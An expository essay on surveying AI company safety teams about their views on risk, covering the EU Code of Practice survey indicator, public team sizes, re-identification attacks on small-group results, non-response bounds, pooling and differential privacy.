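# Anonymity and small numbers in measuring safety sentiment in AI research teams

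## What companies are asked to measure, and from how few people

Safety sentiment is what an AI company's staff think about how their employer handles AI risk, including whether they feel able to raise concerns. A company can measure it with a staff survey, as it would job satisfaction. But the best-informed answers come from the few people in safety teams, which mainly assess or reduce risks from the company's models. Several of these teams have fewer than ten members, and in a group that small, someone who reads the results can often work out who gave which answer.

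A board or a regulator wants the survey to give early warning that staff see a danger or are afraid to report one. Staff can see a danger without being afraid to report it. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, reports that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. Fear is harder to observe from outside. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that Musk's AI company xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he planned to give to its leadership. If his account is right, his former colleagues had a reason not to report their own concerns.

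Other warnings come from people who are leaving. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a resignation essay that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that the companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to include culture as well as rules. A survey can collect such concerns while the people who hold them still work there.

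Reporting channels serve the same purpose, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous one. But a channel only works if someone decides to use it, and a lack of reports could mean either that staff have nothing to report or that they are afraid to report it. A survey reaches everyone, including people who would never file a report.

### Measure 8.3 of the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions this kind of survey. The European Commission released the Code on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators presume that those adhering to the Code comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support in July, and Meta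 said it would not sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 companies. Under Measure 8.3, a signatory promises to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people responsible for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as cyber attacks or the loss of human control over a model. The measure gives seven example indicators of such a culture. The fourth is that anonymous surveys find staff "comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits those risks.

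The survey is only an example. The list of indicators ends in "and/or", so a signatory can cite other evidence of a healthy culture without surveying anyone. Measure 8.1, on who inside the company is responsible for risk, is firmer. It lists arrangements, and a company that adopts all of them, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure.

Measure 8.3 also sets no group size, response rate or method. It leaves open who runs the survey, how often, and what share of staff must be comfortable. The chapter's glossary has no entry for "anonymous". For tests of AI models, the same glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as possible signs of a sound evaluation, but Measure 8.3 has no equivalent for surveys of people.

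It is not even clear who should be surveyed. The Measure is about the people responsible for systemic risk, while the survey indicator refers to "staff". A company could satisfy the indicator's wording by surveying its whole workforce and reporting one percentage, even though that figure would show almost nothing about its safety teams.

The questions also cover only part of safety sentiment. They measure comfort, awareness and understanding, but not whether staff think a model is dangerous or whether management acted on the last warning. The X employees who warned their managers in meetings might have scored well on all three measures. A board that wants to know what its researchers are worried about has to add its own questions, and honest answers to those are the most likely to be distinctive.

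METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn the indicator into a commitment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer. The developer promises to survey staff regularly, "preserving anonymity", but the draft again specifies no group size or method. Oddly, the developer also commits to finding that staff are comfortable, as in the Code. Only a favorable result meets that commitment, so an employer has a reason to prefer questions and groupings that produce one.

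The rest of the list gives limited protection to a respondent whom the employer identifies. The seventh indicator covers not retaliating against people who give information on systemic risks to the competent authorities, and that wording does not obviously include answers to the employer's own survey. A recital leaves the EU's whistleblower directive in force alongside the Measure, but it is at best doubtful that ticking "disagree" on a form counts as a protected report.

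No signatory appears to have published results from a survey of this kind. The closest thing to a systematic check is a November 2025 comparison of company frameworks with the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Its entries on culture cover reporting channels and protection from retaliation at Anthropic and a "Raising Concerns Policy" at OpenAI, but include no survey results. This is weak evidence that none have been published, because the comparison's summary of Measure 8.3 omits the survey indicator and its compilers may not have looked for any. xAI intends to publish an employee survey, but on a different subject, important future developments in AI.

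A company could also have run a survey and kept the result private. CSET notes that signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions.

### How large the teams are

AI companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety, and most of the public figures for single teams come from journalists. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026) gives the size of that team, which OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025) profiles the Anthropic team that studies the effects of AI on society. The Decoder reported that Anthropic moved that team and two others into the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute sent the companies a questionnaire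 that included the number of technical staff on each safety team.

| Team | People | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, AI safety | 2 or 3 | most of 2025 | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | 7 | early 2026, at its closure | Platformer |
| Anthropic, societal impacts | 9, of more than 2,000 staff | December 2025 | The Verge |
| Z.ai, Safety Center | "10+" technical staff | mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |
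| Anthropic Institute | around 30 | March 2026 | The Decoder |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | no public figure | mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic, alignment science, interpretability, safeguards | no public figure | mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta, preparedness, red teaming and alignment | no public figure | mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind, all safety teams | no answer printed | mid-2026 | Future of Life Institute |

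Two of the small teams, OpenAI's mission alignment team and Anthropic's societal impacts team, are borderline cases because testing models for dangerous abilities was not their main task. The teams that do this testing at the larger companies are probably bigger. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast xAI's two or three people with "dozens" on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Those dozens may still be split into small working groups. In its answer to the questionnaire, OpenAI names eight subteams and projects, including dangerous capability evaluations and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), but does not say how many people work on any of them.

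Estimates for whole companies disagree widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint also carried, asked the companies for figures, got none, and turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The first three companies called the estimates too low and again declined to supply their own. A rough outside estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is lower still, with 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Definitions explain part of the gap, because Glass.ai included bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts.

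The teams also change quickly. OpenAI moved the seven mission alignment staff to other teams. Anthropic's team of nine became part of a group of about thirty within months. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but it is undisputed that senior staff within existing teams were assigned areas such as biological and cyber risk. A group surveyed one year may therefore no longer exist the next. If one senior person leads the work on biological risk, a result or comment that refers to the role identifies that person.

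### Anonymous, confidential and identified surveys

Staff surveys differ in who can link an answer to the person who gave it. In an identified survey, the employer can, because the form carries a name or a manager asks the questions in person. This lets the employer follow up, which matters if the answer is "I think this evaluation was wrong", but it requires the most trust from staff.

In a confidential survey, the administrator can link people to their answers but promises not to disclose the link. Each employee typically receives a personal web address, which lets the administrator remind only those who have not replied, add team and length of service from personnel records, and compare one person's answers from year to year. Employees are protected only by the promise and whatever security the administrator has in place, so a breach, a court order or a change of policy could expose the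 link.

In an anonymous survey, nobody, including the administrator, has a record linking answers to people. Everyone might use the same web address, with no login and no record of who opened it. The administrator therefore knows only what respondents choose to enter, so producing a result for one team requires asking people which team they belong to. Each answer to a question like this narrows down who they are.

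By these definitions, a survey with personal links is confidential, even if the invitation calls it anonymous. The Code's indicator refers to anonymous surveys, but the chapter doesn't define the term, so a company could easily apply it to either design.

Someone may still be able to identify a respondent after the link between respondents and their answers is removed. The risk depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have given a particular answer as far as an observer knows. That size varies with the observer. Suppose a comment in a strictly anonymous company-wide survey complains that managers cut short the tests for biological risk. To a member of the public, the writer could be any of thousands of employees. A colleague who knows that five people worked on those tests can narrow the set to five, and a manager who remembers which of the five objected at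 the time can narrow it to one.

### A team of twelve

In an invented example, a safety team of twelve people reports to one manager inside a research division of 412. The team's size is close to several of the public figures. The company asks all 412 people whether they feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, and everyone replies. The manager, who is one of the other 400 people in the division, reads the team's results.

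Suppose that 360 of the 400 others (90%) say yes. If eleven of the twelve safety staff also say yes, the division's result is 371 out of 412, or 90%. If all twelve say no, it is 360 out of 412, or 87%. A board that sees only the division's figure would have to infer the safety team's shift from a drop of less than three percentage points, which an ordinary change of mood elsewhere could also produce. Yet an administrator with a minimum cell size, the smallest number of respondents for which it will report a group's results, might publish only the division's figure.

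When the team's result is reported separately, the difference between the two cases is obvious, with eleven of twelve people saying yes in one and none in the other. One changed answer moves the team's figure by 8.3 percentage points, against 0.24 for the division. This sensitivity makes the team's figure useful as a warning, but it also exposes the respondents, because the smaller the group, the more its result reveals about the group and each of its members. If eleven say yes, the manager knows that exactly one of the twelve is uncomfortable, and probably has a guess about who it is. If none do, the manager knows all twelve answers.

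## How published results and metadata identify people in a team of twelve

The usual protection for a small team is a minimum cell size. With a minimum of ten, survey software shows results for twelve respondents but hides results for nine. The rule applies to each result separately, but a manager can compare results, look at personnel data and use what they already understand of the team's views.

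### Minimum cell size and k-anonymity

Sweeney (2002) stated this rule formally in *k-Anonymity*. In her example, a state agency had released the medical records of about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families without names but with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where William Weld, then governor, lived. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code.

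Statisticians call a combination such as birth date, sex and ZIP code a quasi-identifier, because it can single someone out without containing a name. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these values in it appears at least k times. A publisher can achieve this by making the data coarser, for example by publishing only the year of birth. Someone who looks up a person they know then finds at least k matching records and can't tell which is that person's. A minimum cell size applies the same idea to survey reports, by requiring every reported number to be based on at least k people.

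Official statisticians often accept a minimum of three respondents per result (k = 3). The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for UK government statisticians, explains why. A result from one person is that person's answer. If two people contribute, each can remove their own answer and work out the other's. Three are usually enough, assuming no respondent can identify more than one of the others.

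That assumption is a poor fit for a safety team. The guidance warns that the assumption may fail for some clustered samples, such as pupils who filled in a questionnaire in the same room and are likely to know several other respondents. Government surveys also typically sample less than 1% of the population, so a reader can't be sure that a given person took part, whereas a staff survey invites everyone. For samples that include a large share of a group, the guidance recommends the stricter precautions that apply to a census.

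### Subtracting one result from another

Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for researchers who work with confidential data, lists three checks for any table of counts: low counts, differencing and class disclosure, where everyone in a group falls into the same category. A minimum cell size deals only with low counts.

Differencing means subtracting one published result from another to recover the answers of the few people counted in only one of them. Suppose the manager is now one of the twelve people in the safety team, and the minimum group size is ten. Everyone rates the statement "I can raise safety concerns here" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The software reports an average of 3.5 for the team. Someone then filters managers out of the report and gets an average of 3.7 for the other eleven. Both groups meet the minimum.

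Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too, and very few totals fit.

| Group | Published average | Totals that round to it | Whole number in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 3.5 | 41.4 to just under 42.6 | 42 |
| Eleven without the manager | 3.7 | 40.15 to just under 41.25 | 41 |

The manager must have answered 42 − 41 = 1, the lowest score possible. Rounding to one decimal place didn't prevent this, and it rarely does with groups this small. Twelve answers can produce 49 different totals (12 to 60) and 41 different rounded averages (1.0 to 5.0), of which 33 fit only one total and the other eight fit two. If the averages were rounded to whole numbers, both groups would show a 4 and the manager could have given any answer. Whole numbers would hide the manager's answer, but they would also make a team average of 3.5 look the same as one of 4.4.

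The subtraction can also expose the score of a group that the software has hidden, because the hidden answers usually still count towards a larger total. 15Five, which sells staff survey software, includes answers from groups below its minimum size in a company's overall score. Culture Amp, a competitor, warns customers about this risk. Ellis, in *Confidentiality Protections in Reporting*, describes a company of eight people with an overall score of 85%. The seven people in the Tech team score 90%, and the software hides the score of the only respondent in Legal. Eight times 0.85 is 6.8 and seven times 0.9 is 6.3, so the employee in Legal scored the remaining 0.5, or 50%.

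An administrator who checks tables separately can easily miss what they reveal together. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, a guide to releasing results from health data, gives an example in which one table shows eight people aged 21 to 30 with heart disease and another shows seven men of that age with the disease. Neither number looks alarming, but together they reveal that one woman in that age group has heart disease.

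Software can search for such combinations across many results at once. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tested an attack on counts from US census data, with fewer published counts than people. The attacker knew all of a target's characteristics except a sensitive one, and had a similar data set for comparison. The program first checked whether only one value of the sensitive characteristic fit all the counts. If several did, it estimated the most likely. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it found 14% of the true cases. The experiment did not involve staff surveys, but a colleague knows much of what the attacker knew, and a report that breaks each question down by team, office and length of service provides similar data.

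The same subtraction works between two survey rounds if someone leaves, but it requires assuming that the other answers didn't change. Say the twelve average 3.5 in spring, one person resigns, and the remaining eleven average 3.7 in autumn. If none of the eleven changed their answers, the person who left had answered 1. More generally, that person's answer was 1 plus the net change in the other eleven people's total. If two of them had each moved up a point and the rest had stayed the same, the person who left had answered 3, and a manager who assumed no change would have guessed two points too low. Some answers will probably change over six months, so this inference is much weaker than the one from a single round.

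A dashboard that updates as replies come in makes the assumption unnecessary. If it shows 3.7 after eleven replies and 3.5 after the twelfth, the last person to reply answered 1. The administrator can prevent this by showing no results until the survey closes. For separate rounds, the Government Analysis Function recommends, in companion guidance on administrative data, keeping a log of everything already released so that analysts can check new tables against old ones.

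### Hiding a second group

In the example of the manager who answered 1, the software never displayed the manager's score. To protect that score, the software also has to hide the average for either the twelve or the eleven. Suppression, the withholding of a result to protect the people behind it, therefore tends to spread from the small group to one large enough to report.

Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide* to Viva Glint, its staff survey product, gives an example in which four teams have 10, 7, 5 and 1 respondents, and the minimum for showing a team's results is five. The software hides the results of the team with one respondent. It also hides those of the team with five, the next smallest, because a reader who had that team's score could calculate the single respondent's score.

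Readers can still work out roughly how the six people whose results are hidden scored as a group. The overall score for the 23 respondents is 73, and the two visible teams, with 17 people between them, both score 76. The other six must therefore average about 64.5, or between 61 and 68 after allowing for rounding. Nobody can tell from this how any one of them answered, but everyone can see that the six are, on average, less satisfied than their colleagues.

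Microsoft's software also doesn't extend this protection to teams with two respondents. If Dave's team had two, it would show Michelle's score again, on the grounds that working out both individual answers would be difficult. That may be true for an outsider, but a reader could still calculate the average of the two, and either respondent could use that average and their own answer to work out the other's. The official minimum of three is meant to prevent this. Culture Amp's recommended default, "Basic", has a similar gap. According to Ellis, it hides a second group only to protect a single respondent, while "Strong" does so to protect any group below the minimum. A company with small safety teams needs the "Strong" setting.

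That setting may also hide the safety team's result. Suppose a research division has a policy team of three and a safety team of twelve, and all its other teams are larger. To protect the policy team, the software also hides the result of the next smallest team, which is the safety team, even though twelve is above the minimum of ten.

The losses grow quickly with more categories. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a table of three benefits by four age groups, in which several cells contain a 0 or a 1. Protecting those cells means hiding nine of the twelve, and the Function acknowledges that "little useful information remains". The US census raised the same problem on a far larger scale. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here’s How and Why*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) found that incomplete suppression only partly protected against reconstruction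 of the underlying records and made the data useless for their main legal purpose, drawing electoral districts.

Another option is to alter the small numbers instead of hiding them. *iLBA* (2026), a software package for tables of counts, replaces each small count with zero or the minimum. It then adjusts the totals so subtraction doesn't recover the originals. Readers get a complete table, but some of its numbers are deliberately wrong.

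### When everyone gives the same answer

If everyone in a group gives the same answer, publishing the result reveals each person's answer without any subtraction, even in a group of 500.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*. In their example, Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob and looks for his record in a hospital's published 4-anonymous table. Four records match his age and ZIP code, and all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

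If a sensitive characteristic has three equally likely values, a group of five will all share the same value by chance with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. Answers to staff surveys are less evenly split, so unanimity is more common. If 90% of employees say yes to a question, independently of each other, a team of twelve will all say yes 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Teammates also attend the same meetings and see the same decisions, so their answers are probably more alike than independent answers would be.

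The formal response is ℓ-diversity. It requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive characteristic, in this case the survey answer. The loosest version simply counts distinct answers. By that standard a team with eleven "no" answers and one "yes" is 2-diverse, although a manager who guessed "no" for any member would be right eleven times out of twelve. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

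−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

Here p(s) is the share of the group that gave answer s. The team with eleven "no" answers has an ℓ of only 1.33. Twelve people reach an ℓ of 2 on a yes-or-no question only if they split six to six, so a company that applied this version would hide almost every such result.

ℓ-diversity gives some protection against readers who already know something about a colleague. To work out one person's answer, a reader must rule out ℓ − 1 alternatives. If four answers, including 5, are well represented in a team, knowing that a colleague would never choose 5 still leaves three possibilities.

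This helps less when different answers mean much the same thing. A team split evenly between 1 and 2 on the five-point scale is 2-diverse, yet everyone in it has disagreed. The privacy writer who blogs as Ted makes the same point with salaries of €20,000 and €20,100. For such data he recommends t-closeness, a later standard that requires the answers in each group to resemble those in the whole data set. That would defeat the purpose of a safety sentiment survey, because the company would have to hide the safety team's result when the team disagreed with everyone else.

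Some answers also need less protection than others. A Purdue University course handout gives the example of HIV tests, where people mind much less if others learn that they tested negative, so a group with only negative results hardly needs diversity. But a survey administrator who hides unanimous discomfort has to hide unanimous comfort too, because otherwise a manager who saw a blank for a team of twelve would know what it meant.

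### Metadata and individual answers

Someone who can open the file of individual answers also sees metadata, the details that the survey software stores with each answer. Suppose the metadata includes three bands for length of service, two offices and two job families. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations for twelve people. If each person has a different combination, anyone with the file and a staff directory can identify all twelve.

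Real teams are less evenly spread. If every combination were equally likely for each person, an average of 4.6 of the twelve would have a combination that no one else shared. Perhaps more typically, seven people are researchers at headquarters with similar lengths of service, which makes them harder to tell apart, but the one engineer in London who joined last year can be identified from those details alone. Any colleague can look that engineer up in the staff directory, whereas Sweeney had to buy a voter list to find the governor.

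Some products also keep each response linked to the person who gave it. Microsoft says that Viva Glint connects scores to individuals to analyse different groups, and that only administrators can view the raw data file. 15Five describes its engagement surveys as "confidential — not anonymous" and links responses to employee accounts. Its exit surveys have no minimum group size. Administrators can read individual exit responses, and managers can too if the company enables a setting. If a researcher resigns over a safety problem and explains why in the exit survey, the manager they disagreed with may therefore be able to read the explanation.

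The reminders that personal survey links make possible can also alarm staff. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes an employee who got an email telling her that she had not completed her survey. A Forbes columnist told her that answering truthfully might be risky. The email proves only that someone was tracking participation, since software can store the list of who has replied separately from the answers, but she had no way to check whether it did.

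A list of who has replied can help identify people even if it shows no answers. If a manager knows that two of the twelve have not replied, the anonymity set for every answer falls to ten. A manager who also has a live dashboard can use the list to name the last person to reply. Access to such lists is often configurable. Workday, for example, lets customers decide who can see the list of surveyed employees within a segment.

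Submission times and devices can also identify people. A reply submitted at 3 a.m. California time points to the team's only member in London, and one from a Linux laptop may point to the only person who uses one. Row order can identify people too. Sweeney shows that two k-anonymous tables can expose people if both list them in the same order, because a reader can match the rows by position. If a survey file is sorted by submission time, a colleague who saw someone finish first knows which row is theirs.

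An administrator can prevent much of this by shuffling the rows, deleting timestamps and device information, and asking respondents for no personal details except their team. The company then can't compare results by office or length of service, but this is a small loss in a team of twelve.

### What colleagues already know

In a small team, most people know roughly where the others stand. Suppose three members have said in meetings that the company released a model too early, and three of the twelve then disagree with the survey statement "We release models only when they are safe." Any three of the twelve could have given those answers, but a manager will attribute them to the three who spoke up. The anonymity set for that view is closer to three people than twelve. If four people disagree, the manager will look for the fourth among the other nine.

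No minimum cell size can change this, because the knowledge comes from outside the survey. Machanavajjhala and colleagues accept that nobody can publish useful data and also protect it against a reader with unlimited background knowledge.

The three have little to lose if the manager sees their answers to the question about releases, because they have already stated that view openly. But if the manager can see each person's full set of answers, one recognisable opinion is enough to identify someone's row, which may also show that the person distrusts the head of research or is looking for another job.

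The manager may also be wrong. Suppose that, after the meetings, managers reassured two of the three critics, while two members who had said nothing became worried. The survey still finds three people who disagree. A manager who blames the original three is right about one, wrong about two, and unaware of the two new critics. Machanavajjhala and colleagues describe a similar error, in which someone knows that a disease is common at Bob's age but doesn't know that Bob is a doctor and that the disease is rare among doctors. They note that extra knowledge improves guesses on average but can make a particular guess worse.

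Publishing a rare answer can prompt people to guess who gave it. The Government Analysis Function warns that a count of one may encourage others to look for the person, and that the threat of this can cause distress even if nobody succeeds. In a team of twelve, a single "no" also puts the eleven people who said yes under some suspicion. Anyone the manager wrongly suspects can't easily clear their name, because an anonymous survey keeps no record of who gave which answer, and the administrator of a confidential survey could clear them only by breaking the promise of confidentiality.

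## What small numbers, pooling and added noise do to the signal

A manager may be able to work out who gave which answer from the results of a team of twelve, while a board may learn too little from them about the team's views on safety. The board has to decide how much it can conclude when some of the twelve don't reply, and how much it can still conclude after the company has merged or altered the figures to protect the team's anonymity.

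### Nine replies from twelve people

Suppose nine of the twelve reply. Each person now accounts for 11 percentage points of the result (1/9), up from 8.3 when everyone replied. If one person moves from 4 (agree) to 2 (disagree) on the five-point scale and the other eight don't change their answers, the average falls by 2/9, or 0.22. If the nine answers added up to 34 before, the average falls from 3.8 to 3.6. One person's change of mind then looks like a slight dip in the whole team's mood.

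The three missing answers matter more. Say two of the nine feel unsafe raising concerns, which is 22%. If the three silent members all feel safe, the share in the whole team is two of twelve, or 17%. If none of them do, it is five of twelve, or 42%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general formula for election polls:

m × r ≤ true share ≤ m × r + (1 − r)

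Here m is the share among those who replied (2/9) and r is the response rate (9/12). The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't reply, which is 25 points here. The average for all twelve also has a range. It could be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.1, because each of the three missing answers could be anything from 1 to 5. That range is much wider than the 0.22 that one person's change of mind produced.

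The three who didn't reply may have been on leave, or they may be the most worried, since not replying is the easiest way to avoid being recognized. A company that reports 22% assumes the three resemble the nine who answered. Survey designers usually make this assumption, although *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a paper on measuring poverty in Australia, calls it implausible for voluntary surveys.

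If the board wants a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range, here 29%, because it minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 12.5 points, while 22% can be wrong by 19. For an early warning, the top of the range may be more useful. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimating regional opinion, accepts using one end of a range as a worst case for a particular policy question. Here the top of the range is above a third, so a board that would step in if a third of the team felt unsafe can't rule out that they do.

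Non-response can also make safety sentiment appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose everyone replies in spring and three of the twelve feel unsafe (25%). By autumn, two of those three have stopped trusting the survey and don't reply, so the result is one in ten (10%). The reported figure has improved by 15 points, although nobody has changed their mind about safety and trust in the survey has fallen. The range for autumn, 8% to 25%, still includes the true figure.

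### Why the usual margin of error misleads

An ordinary margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to be from the population behind it. A staff survey invites everyone, so it is a census with missing answers rather than a random sample. If all twelve people on a team reply and three feel unsafe, the share is exactly 25%, yet the standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a margin of about 25 points either way.

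With nine replies the formula gives 22% plus or minus 27 points, or −5% to 49%. The true figure can't be below 17%, because two of the twelve have already said that they feel unsafe. A statistical correction for samples that cover much of a small population narrows the range to between 8% and 36%. This still includes 8%, which would be only one person, and now excludes 42%, which is possible. The correction fails because it assumes that chance decided who didn't reply.

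The usual margin of error in opinion polls tends to be too small, as AAPOR, the US pollsters' association, admits in *Building trust through more realistic expectations*. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 New York Times/Siena poll with 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4% and a stated margin of 2.8 points. If the pollsters assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, the formula gives a total margin of about 49 points. For the team, where nine of twelve colleagues replied, it gives 12.5 points. By this strict standard, the replies reveal more about the team than the poll does about the electorate.

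Probability is still useful for judging whether a change in the count reflects a change in the team's circumstances, because people answer differently on different days. If each of the twelve team members independently has a 10% chance of answering "unsafe" in any survey, three or more will do so 11% of the time even if nothing has changed. Six or more will do so about once in 1,800 surveys. Teammates react to the same events, so large swings are probably more common than this calculation suggests. Three people who say they feel unsafe may deserve a response even if the cause was a bad week.

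### Pooling with other teams

The standard way to protect a small team is pooling, or combining several teams or survey rounds so that the reported group is larger. Suppose a division has a safety team of 12 and 400 other people. If 20 of the others feel unsafe and nobody in the safety team does, the division's figure is 20/412, or 4.9%. If six of the safety team then come to feel unsafe, the figure rises to 26/412, or 6.3%.

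The team has gone from 0% to 50%, but the published number has risen by only 1.5 points because the team makes up 2.9% of the division. That rise is small compared with the uncertainty from missing answers. If three quarters of the division reply, the range of possible values for the whole division is again 25 points wide.

A better choice of pool loses less of the signal. If the company combines four safety teams of twelve, the same six people move the figure from 0% to 12.5%. If a leadership decision leaves six people in each of the four teams feeling unsafe, the pooled figure is 50%, the same as each team's own. Pooling therefore works reasonably well for concerns about the company's leadership but badly for trouble with one team's manager, where staff may have the most reason to want protection.

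Government statisticians face a similar problem when a national survey reaches only a few people in each district, so they often estimate each district's result with a model that also uses data from other districts. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that one popular method already provides some measurable privacy if the agency publishes random draws from the model instead of fixed estimates. But such a model would typically pull a safety team's result towards that of the rest of the division, on the assumption that the two are alike, when the board runs the survey partly to find out whether they are.

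### Averaging over several surveys

A company can also pool results over time by surveying the team every quarter and publishing the average of the last four surveys. Suppose nobody feels unsafe for a year, and then six of the twelve do.

| Survey | Feel unsafe | Share | Four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% |
| First quarter after | 6 of 12 | 50% | 12.5% |
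| Second quarter | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% |
| Third quarter | 6 of 12 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Fourth quarter | 6 of 12 | 50% | 50% |

A board that has agreed to act at 30% acts after the third survey, six months later than it could have. If the problem lasts for only one quarter, the average rises only to 12.5% and stays there for four surveys, so a short crisis looks to the board like a year of mild unease.

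This delay protects privacy less than it seems to. When the average rises by 12.5 points, the newest quarter must be 4 × 12.5 = 50 points above the quarter that dropped out. A manager who remembers that the old figure was zero can therefore work out that the new one is 50. Publishing one average a year, with no overlap, prevents this subtraction but lengthens the delay. The company also shouldn't count four rounds as 48 respondents when it applies its minimum cell size, because the same twelve people gave all the answers.

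Staff turnover makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose that six of a team's twelve members feel unsafe for two quarters, then three of those six resign and are replaced by three newcomers who feel safe. The quarterly figure drops from 50% to 25%. After two quarters at the new level, the four-quarter average is 37.5%, which describes neither the old team nor the present one. Of the nine people who stayed, three (33%) felt unsafe throughout. The board would need that figure to see that nothing has improved, but to calculate it the administrator has to link answers across rounds, which an anonymous survey rules out. Publishing it next to the full team's result would also let readers work out how the leavers had answered.

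### Differential privacy

Pooled figures are still exact, so someone who knows enough about the other people in the pool can subtract them. Differential privacy limits what such a person can learn. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2025, put the promise in plain words: the chance of any published result is about the same whether or not a given person contributes their data. The formal version is:

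Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

M is the randomized procedure that turns answers into a published result. D₁ and D₂ are two sets of answers that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee.

Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, explains ε with an invented survey about potatoes. Taro dislikes them and doesn't want her potato-loving neighbour to find out. If ε is ln 2, the factor e^ε is 2, and the published results can at most double the neighbour's confidence that she dislikes them. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7, and the results can multiply the odds by at most that much. Suppose a manager knows how eleven people in a team of twelve answered and thinks there is a 25% chance that the twelfth feels unsafe. An exact count would reveal that person's answer.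 A count with ε = 1 can raise the manager's estimate to 48% at most.

The usual method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is 1.4 people, or 12 points in a team of twelve. The noise stays within three people, or 25 points, 95% of the time. The noise doesn't depend on group size, so in the division of 412 its standard deviation is only 0.3 points.

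| ε | Most the odds can change | Standard deviation of the noise, in people | In points, for a team of twelve | Chance that rounding gives the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 5.7 | 47 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 12 | 39% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.5 | 4 | 78% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.1 | 1 | 99% |

Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as conservative and note that many organisations have used values up to 20. For a single count in a team of twelve, an ε of 10 would give almost no protection, because anyone could round the published figure to get the true one.

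Ravi (2026), in *Your bids are showing*, tested added noise against a well-informed attacker, using the prices at which Texas power plants offer electricity. Each plant accounts for a large share of its group's total, and rivals know a lot about each other. Without noise in the totals, an attacker who knew every other plant's offers could calculate the target's share of high-priced offers exactly. After Ravi added noise with an ε of 10 for each plant's whole year, the correlation between the attacker's estimates and the truth fell to 0.23.

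The guarantee has limits that matter to a small team. It covers only what the company publishes, so it doesn't protect the original answers if they leak. Hard garbling, which turns a random share of "no" answers into "yes" as the survey records them, also protects the stored answers. The guarantee also doesn't prevent conclusions about the group. If the noisy count suggests that nearly everyone in the team feels unsafe, a manager can reasonably conclude that any particular member does, and would have concluded much the same without that member's answer.

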